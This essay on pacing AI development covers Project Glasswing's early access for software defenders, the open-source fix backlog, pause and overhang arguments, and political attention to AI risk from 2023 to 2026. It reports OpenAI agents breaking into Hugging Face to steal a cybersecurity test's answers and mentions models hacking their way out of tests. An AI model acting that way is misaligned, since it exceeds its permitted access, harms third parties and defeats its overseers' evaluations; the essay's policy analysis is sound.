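Adapting to a new technology usually takes longer than buying it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after the first power station opened, until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can kill people.

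Staff also have to learn when a model is wrong, and some of that knowledge goes out of date with each new model. Liability is another obstacle. A hospital that lets AI read scans is still responsible for missed tumours, but cannot be sure how a court will treat such a mistake until judges have ruled on a similar case. The judges may need training too, as those in New Orleans did with facial recognition.

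Public bodies have to fit purchases into annual budgets, invite bids and consider privacy. Schools also plan their courses and examinations well in advance. New York State took 33 months to suspend biometric technology in schools, study it and decide what to allow.

Rapid progress can be a reason to delay adopting AI. If a school district needs eighteen months to choose, test and buy a system, and a better model appears every six months, three newer models will be out before pupils use the one it chose. The district may sensibly put off the decision, or buy something that requires little reorganisation. A slowdown would make it safer to reorganise a timetable or a hospital ward around a particular system. It would do less to settle questions of liability, since courts would still have to wait for cases.

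### A head start for defenders

Cybersecurity has an unusually well-documented case of a developer giving people time to adapt. Anthropic had kept its model Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026 it began sharing the model with organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. One of the first discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

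OpenAI had a similar programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that AI companies were now helping decide which defenders could use the most advanced tools.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By then, Anthropic considered its safeguards robust enough.

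The launch partners therefore had nine weeks before the general release, and many had several weeks of earlier access as well. The 150 newcomers had one week at most.

Defenders still had an advantage after the release, though. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity to a weaker model, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5, the same model without those restrictions, only to approved defenders. Outside testers found no general way round the safeguards, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief trial. Attackers would catch up fully once they had an equally capable model without such safeguards. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. On that estimate, the first partners had 8 to 14 months from the launch before attackers could fully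 catch up.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. But Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that most of the partners' repairs are invisible from outside, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own software without announcing it.

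More information is available on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) published the later ones.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
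|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 more fixes. The share of reported flaws that were fixed doubled, but the number without a known fix tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At about 3.2 fixes a day, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual work is probably less, since some reports are duplicates and maintainers will decide that others do not need a fix.

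*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes, with only 15 since early September. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every fix that maintainers are known to have released, whether or not they answered the bug report. The larger number seems the better measure of repair. Both VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the subject.

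VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them in time, but the count doesn't show which.

### What held up the repairs

Someone has to check that each possible flaw is real, write a report, design a fix and test it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, or 17%. They confirmed 94% of those, but that rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how fast flaws are reported, and it had confirmed some flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

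The volunteers who received the reports were short of time as well. In May, maintainers needed two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others asked for reports without the outside check, which meant they had to check the reports themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports. Since late October, they have required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported publicly because they were receiving so many reports from all sources.

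Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to fix more than 2,100, over three times the number of open-source fixes known by November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. A better model would have done little to shorten that wait.

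Much of Anthropic's help came as credits for using its models. At the launch it promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits in August, this time mainly for fixing flaws and automating repairs. The credits will help if AI can take over more of the checking, but they do not pay volunteer maintainers to spend more time on it. Salaries would, and funding them does not require slowing AI development.

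A fix also protects only the people who install it. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Users therefore have less time to check that an update won't break anything. Microsoft, for example, traced a November outage of almost 24 hours to a bug in a July update.

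At the recent rate, an extra 60 to 90 days, the length of the waiting period Amodei proposed, would allow about 200 to 290 more open-source fixes. A year would allow about 1,200, roughly a quarter of the backlog. A slowdown would also delay models that could find flaws Mythos had missed. But existing models would keep finding flaws much faster than people fixed them, so the backlog would still grow unless more people worked on repairs.

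### If people set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of AI's effects on society to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. They regard AI as a transformative technology and think institutions need serious reform. They see alignment as only one of many defences society should have, and consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

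If they are right, a slowdown would sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems to, because most organisations have hardly begun to use today's models and could go on benefiting from them for years. It is also less necessary than it looks, because society already has some of the time that a slowdown is meant to provide. A model that could do an accountant's job does not put accountants out of work on the day of its release, because employers still have to trust it, connect it to their records and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

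Slow adoption offers much less protection against people who want to do harm. A criminal gang can try a new model without going through procurement or worrying about liability, while the hospital it attacks has to test each update. A general delay gives the hospital more time before the gang gets the next model. Early access for defenders gives the hospital an advantage over the gang, so Glasswing was a sensible idea even though repairs were slow.

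The AI companies are another exception. They can adopt their own models at once, and only a few organisations would have to change for AI to automate their research. Slow adoption in schools and courts would not delay this. Someone could therefore agree with Kapoor and colleagues about the economy and still want more time before AI research is automated.

Much resilience work does not depend on a slowdown. A government can pay software maintainers, train judges or clarify liability while development continues. It would have a better case for asking AI companies to wait if it had already started this work.

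### Problems that later AI may not solve

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against putting such work off on the grounds that better AI might soon do it. They think AI that can substitute for human researchers might compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that society would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, the rights of digital beings, and the ownership of resources in space.

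MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arise before aligned superintelligence exists, and that some opportunities to deal with them will have passed by the time it does. They are responding to the many people who expect superintelligence and assume that everything depends on alignment, because humanity loses control if it fails and aligned AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. They also consider how and when people would use such AI's help, since even an excellent adviser is of limited use to a government that consults it too late or ignores it.

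Legislators could lose the chance to pass some laws, such as a constitutional limit on who may control the most powerful AI. They can pass this limit while power is still divided, but a group that already had sole control might refuse to accept it. A slowdown gives legislators more time to act.

A slowdown is less clearly helpful with problems that have already arrived. It would give software maintainers more time to work, but it would also delay any later model that could check and repair software more reliably. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether the work is held up by a shortage of people or by inadequate tools. In Glasswing it was mostly a shortage of people, which favours a slowdown, provided that someone uses the time to hire more.

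### Missing the intermediate systems

A pause might leave people less prepared for what comes afterwards. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, supports restraining AI development when safety requires it, and guesses that risks such as mass unemployment and biological weapons strengthen the case. But he also warns in a 2026 essay that an overhang of built-up progress could harm a civilisation that had not adapted to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the same concern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

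When models improve in small steps, people encounter each new ability while it is still limited. Teachers, for example, learn to deal with AI that writes passable essays before they face AI that can complete a whole degree. After a long pause, the next release may be far more capable than the last, and nobody will have had practice with the systems in between.

The usual reply is that existing systems would stay in use during a pause, so firms would go on reorganising, courts would hear their first cases, and maintainers would work through their reports. The survey figures support this, since most employers are far from having adapted to the models of 2026.

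Suppose a new generation of AI arrives at the start of each year from 2027, and society adapts to them one at a time, taking two years for each. By the end of 2030, four generations have arrived and society has adapted to two. If a pause instead prevents new generations in 2029 and 2030, society spends those years adapting to the 2028 generation and has caught up by the end of 2030.

How far behind society is after the pause depends on how much unreleased progress built up during it. If developers release two generations' worth at once, society is two generations behind, just as it would have been without the pause, but it has no experience of the generation in between. If only one generation's worth built up, society is one behind. The pause has a lasting benefit only to the extent that it slowed the underlying research as well as the releases.

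The example assumes that people can adapt only to what they have seen. That seems too strong, since a government can prepare for a flood without experiencing one, but recent events partly support it. IFP pointed out that warnings alone did not prepare the US government for Mythos. Anthropic's programme also showed that there were far too few people to check and fix flaws once a model could find thousands of them. If a pause had begun a year earlier, the old flaws would still have been there, but fewer people would have been working on them.

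This is an argument for pacing development rather than halting it completely. Developers could release modest improvements at intervals and give each one to defenders first, so that people kept learning while the gap stopped widening. A limit on research compute, like the one Larsen and Dean describe, would also let less unreleased progress build up than a ban on releases alone. Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom would instead have developers move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. That might suit alignment researchers, who would have the finished system to study, but schools and employers would have little time to get used to the systems in between.

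### A slow path that is still fast

Even a ten-year delay might not make the adjustment feel gradual to people. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, superintelligence is delayed by ten years, but only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The project recommends the plan's policies and presents their effects as predictions, so it expects employment to collapse if the slowdown works.

Nearly half of all Americans, including children and retirees, have paid work today. A fall to 8% would eliminate more than four-fifths of those jobs, perhaps mostly in the six years or so after the 2029 agreement. The European Union will have taken over four and a half years to go from ordering technical standards for high-risk AI to enforcing the first duties. At that speed, a government could complete about one major set of rules in the time it took most workers to lose their jobs.

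Plan A moves slowly enough to study whether AI is safe, but that may be too fast for a town to replace its main employer. AI at the level of the most brilliant humans might be controllable and still able to do almost everyone's job. The scenario deals with this mostly by paying people a dividend. Giving workers time to retrain would require a lower ceiling on capability for some years, or limits on how quickly employers could replace staff.

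Kapoor and colleagues would question whether work could change that fast. They call the belief that superintelligence will overcome human and organisational obstacles "technological determinism", and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. This disagreement greatly affects what a slowdown is worth. If the obstacles remain, society will have longer to adjust than forecasts of AI capability suggest. But if AI can do the reorganising itself, society could lose that extra time just when people most need it.

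Seven months of Glasswing are some evidence that the obstacles remain for now, because people still had to check and repair the thousands of flaws that a model could find. This was partly a choice, since Anthropic's security product requires a person to approve every fix. Competitors under pressure might drop such a requirement once AI made fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

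## Political attention to AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Political concern about AI risk rose in 2023, fell by early 2025 and rose again in 2026, which gives some evidence of how long attention lasts and what remains after it fades. Governments can lose interest in a problem long before they have finished dealing with it. If officials act mainly when frightened, as Bullock thinks, a successful slowdown could remove the pressure to use the time it provides.

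### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described five stages through which Americans' interest in a public problem tends to rise and fall. He was writing about the environment, but attention to AI from 2023 to 2025 fits these stages fairly well.

| Stage | What happens | Rough counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | The problem exists and experts worry, but the public hardly notices | Researchers' warnings before ChatGPT |
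| Alarmed discovery and enthusiasm | Events alarm the public, and politicians promise a solution | Spring to autumn 2023 |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution would be expensive or take away something they value | Disputes over regulation in 2024 |
| Gradual decline | People become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over | The Paris summit of February 2025 |
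| Post-problem | Attention stays low, with brief revivals, but institutions created earlier keep working | The government testing institutes in 2025 |

Downs expected this cycle when most people do not suffer much from a problem, its causes benefit the majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. AI risk meets the first two conditions, since few people have been harmed by a rogue model and many like using AI. It has not met the third, because new models keep making news. A slowdown would mean less of this news, so AI risk would fit Downs's conditions more closely.

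Later research supports part of this account, finding that American governments have usually created and reorganised agencies when public concern about an issue was at its peak or just afterwards. The first months of a slowdown may therefore be the best time to found an institution, even if its work takes years. Critics think Downs described too many stages and treated each issue in isolation. Researchers who study news coverage add that lobbying, journalists' need for a good story and competition from other issues affect how long attention lasts.

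Institutions created while attention is high can outlast it. The US Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970, near the height of the concern that Downs wrote about, and still exists. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that bursts of attention often leave behind institutions that influence policy for decades.

### From the open letter to the Paris summit

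Political attention to AI risk in 2023 followed new capabilities, without any AI disaster. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed. In July seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and in October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

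Fifteen months after Bletchley, the governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A new model had also contributed to this shift away from caution. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, and many American politicians concluded that they needed to move faster. A frightening model can therefore increase rivalry instead of caution, depending on who built it.

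The public stayed concerned about AI even as political attention to its risks faded. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, four months after the Paris summit. But very few people named AI when Gallup asked each month about the country's most important problem, so politicians could lose interest without losing many votes.

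Legislators also kept paying attention to AI after the first alarm. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023. US federal agencies issued 59 regulations related to AI, up from 25 the year before. These counts cover all AI topics, including faked videos, so they are a poor measure of interest in frontier AI. Counts of news stories have the same weakness, since much of the coverage is about products and share prices. California's legislature did pass a bill on frontier models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

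Private funders of safety research did not lose interest when politicians did, either. Days before the Paris summit, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical work on AI safety. A foundation with a few committed donors can keep funding such work when political priorities change, but it cannot give anyone powers of inspection.

The voluntary commitments of this period had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their public record of keeping the 2023 commitments. The average score was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, though some companies may have done security work that they did not disclose.

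At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of that month, just before the summit opened. Other signatories missed the deadline, and some of the frameworks were vague. But the deadline made several large companies publish frameworks when politicians had largely stopped asking for them.

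### The revival of 2026

The revival also began with a new capability, Anthropic's Mythos, in April. The Trump administration had shown little interest in slowing any American model, but within months it was restricting several. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

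In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which added to the alarm. The agents ran on two models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, and were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the request for slowdown tools that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The statement lists security, oversight and dealing with new risks as reasons the world may need more time. It asks the US government to support work on the tools but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option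 of slowing development later, not a pause.

Collecting so many signatures from rival companies probably took longer than the few days between the news of the break-in and the statement, so the break-in may have drawn attention to the statement more than it prompted it.

Attention rose again in September, driven by people inside the industry. Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction and accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit.

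By 2026, AI had become an election issue. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports on Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. The fund spent $8.2 million to defeat one candidate for Congress in New York, but the man who beat him later called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies.

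Meanwhile, funds that favour regulation were growing. One announced $4 million in spending that October, and another, backed by Anthropic, gave $3 million more to support a long-standing advocate of AI safety in California. Hashim and Irwin attribute much of the change to the incidents of the preceding months and the backlash they caused. This shows that it was hard to overcome voters' worries with money during a run of alarming news, and opponents of regulation may do better in a quieter year.

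### Promises and results by December

| Date | Promise, request or proposal | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing | No programme with a budget and a completion date |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | Evaluators have begun work |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | A task force is meeting, and the companies have agreed dates |
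| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day waiting period and other voluntary steps | Too recent to judge |
| Autumn | Members of Congress propose a federal regulator for frontier AI | No bill has become law |

The accord between President Trump and the companies is less than 400 words long and contains no dates. It calls for "robust internal controls" on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical threats, and asks companies to keep their AI from unintentionally hacking other systems, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

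Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's task force adopted a charter in mid-October. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on the risks from AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, to set up incident reporting.

On 3 December the White House published dates for the companies' commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

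None of these dates had arrived by early December. All the commitments are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish any work. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined a model. Just agreeing on the dates took nine weeks, slightly longer than a 60-day waiting period.

Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, are further along. Amodei wrote in November that they had begun work, which makes this the clearest case from the autumn of a promise being acted on. But this is the company's own account, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller step than giving them the power to stop a training run.

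His November essay also proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the whole frontier. Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following these voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he otherwise criticises Amodei's essay.

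Congress was considering three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any bill that has not passed expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to start again. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session, they would apply from July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect companies to have automated AI research.

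The autumn's activity fits the research on agencies. Officials created a task force and assigned it work while concern was high, but most of the results are due later, when concern may be lower.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

Some critics think AI companies talk about danger because it helps them. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research team, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt competitors who give their models away. Karpf suspects Anthropic will revise its ideas about pacing if they interfere with selling its shares.

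Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei's argument that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He says Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic building ever more powerful AI to set a good example. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Hashim and Irwin, said a friend at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel argued that if people at the companies really believe this, they should publish their evidence.

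The employees' statement is open to such doubts because it asked the government to act and required nothing of the signatories' employers. But the same is true of most requests for regulation, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to less cautious rivals. Anthropic's evaluators and waiting period do place a small burden on the company. The critics' suspicions are a good reason to prefer promises that outsiders can check. Patel's demand would help, since legislators could still use the published evidence after the companies lost interest in pacing.

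### How attention could fade during a slowdown

The most direct cause would be fewer frightening events. Suppose each incident adds one unit of attention, and attention halves every three months. If incidents happen every three months, attention peaks at two units after each incident and falls to one before the next. If a slowdown reduces incidents to one a year, attention peaks at slightly more than one unit and falls to about 0.07. The average falls by three-quarters and the low point by more than nine-tenths. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law would have to keep working on it through that low point.

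These numbers are invented, and a slowdown might reduce incidents by less. People would keep finding new uses, including harmful ones, for existing models. However, journalists and voters may lose interest in incidents that resemble earlier ones. The second escape from a test by a model that hacks its way out will probably get less coverage than the first.

Companies would meanwhile have more reason to lobby. They lose little by supporting a slowdown while it is only an idea, but a limit on training would reduce their income from the day it took effect, while most of the public would notice no benefit. Plan A, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, predicts strong opposition from the leading companies, which it says will find arguments for some other strategy that lets them keep gaining power. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in October, and Hashim and Irwin expect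 its remaining donors to regroup for the 2028 elections.

Lobbying could also weaken a slowdown. Under one form of pacing, outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the law would limit that risk. The AI Futures Project considers this the best design if it works, but warns that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe. A simpler rule, such as reserving 70% of a company's compute for outside customers, is cruder but leaves less room for argument, which matters more when few people outside the industry are paying attention.

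Safety advocates could run short of money and people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provide some of the money for the new political funds, and Anthropic itself supports one. If a slowdown made AI companies less valuable, these donors would have less to give. Staff who care about safety may also move to other jobs once the emergency seems over. Brockman changed his plans because his employees objected, and people who have resigned in protest can no longer apply that kind of pressure.

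A new government could drop the policy, as President Trump did with Biden's executive order. The White House accord would be even easier to drop, since it is voluntary and the task force behind it belongs to one administration. A slowdown that caused visible hardship could also become a partisan issue. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Plan A's limits on the number of robots, which Democrats might want to tighten to protect jobs and Republicans might want to loosen to speed up economic growth.

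### How Plan A might break down

Plan A has a supplement, *Deal Decline*, on the risk that the agreement would deteriorate. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Its individual authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening in the first place at only 3–15%.

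If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, a 48% risk over ten years would mean about 6% a year and 28% over five years. The risk may well vary, since an agreement could be weakest at the start, before the inspections work properly, or later, when the fear that produced it has faded. Either way, anything that needs the full ten years has only about an even chance of getting them, so a government would be wise to begin with the institutions that can be useful early.

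Astral Codex Ten bases its concern about decline on the history of arms control. The two START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the second in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme worked for little more than two years before the United States left it. Neither the second START treaty nor the Iran agreement ended because inspectors lacked the technology to do their job.

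Like Daley, Friedman argues that monitoring alone cannot make a country want to keep its promises, especially as leaders and the balance of power change. Friedman also thinks the plan overestimates what an alarmed president can do, since Congress controls the money, courts protect private property, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, backed by laws that could survive a change of leader.

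A complete halt might be even less stable. The authors think that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade, which is one reason they prefer to keep developing AI slowly. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that continued economic growth, with a dividend for every citizen, would help Plan A keep public support. If this is right, a slowdown that leaves people better off each year is more likely to continue after the initial alarm fades than one that only makes them wait.

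But a slowdown could also fail more dangerously if companies keep building data centres during it. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the computing power that would accumulate under Plan A to dry tinder. If the agreement failed and nobody destroyed the chips, companies could use them all at once in a much faster race. The LessWrong review replies that people would also understand alignment better by then, so a faster race would not necessarily be riskier. That argument holds only if alignment research continued after public attention faded.

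### What could keep the work going

Deadlines are the easiest protection to add. The safety frameworks published just before the Paris summit suggest that even a voluntary deadline can make companies act when few politicians are interested. But companies could meet that deadline with a vague document, so it would be more useful to set a deadline for the accord's auditors to publish their findings.

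The deadline also needs a consequence that applies even if political interest fades. A slowdown designed like New York's moratorium on biometric technology in schools, which continued when its study ran late, would stay in force if Congress lost interest. The companies would then have to get Congress's attention, which they are better able to pay for.

Multi-year budgets protect an institution from one bad year in politics. Salaries are probably the most important thing to fund, since experts who leave during a quiet period will be hard to replace when the next dangerous model appears. Private foundations could fill some gaps in research, but if they paid for a government's inspections, people would question whom the inspectors worked for.

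A standing body can keep a problem on the agenda by reporting on it regularly, but it needs some independence to do so. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now also report informally to a White House office. The risk of the White House suppressing the centre's findings would be greatest when few outsiders were paying attention.

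Harm from AI products already in use would keep some officials working on AI regardless of what happened in frontier development. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin note that the attorneys general followed the pattern of an earlier consumer protection case against Meta. Lawsuits like these can continue for years without new models or new laws, and they give voters a reason to care about AI between emergencies. But they may not sustain interest in slowing frontier development, because a court could make chatbots much safer for teenagers without any government hiring someone who can test a frontier model.
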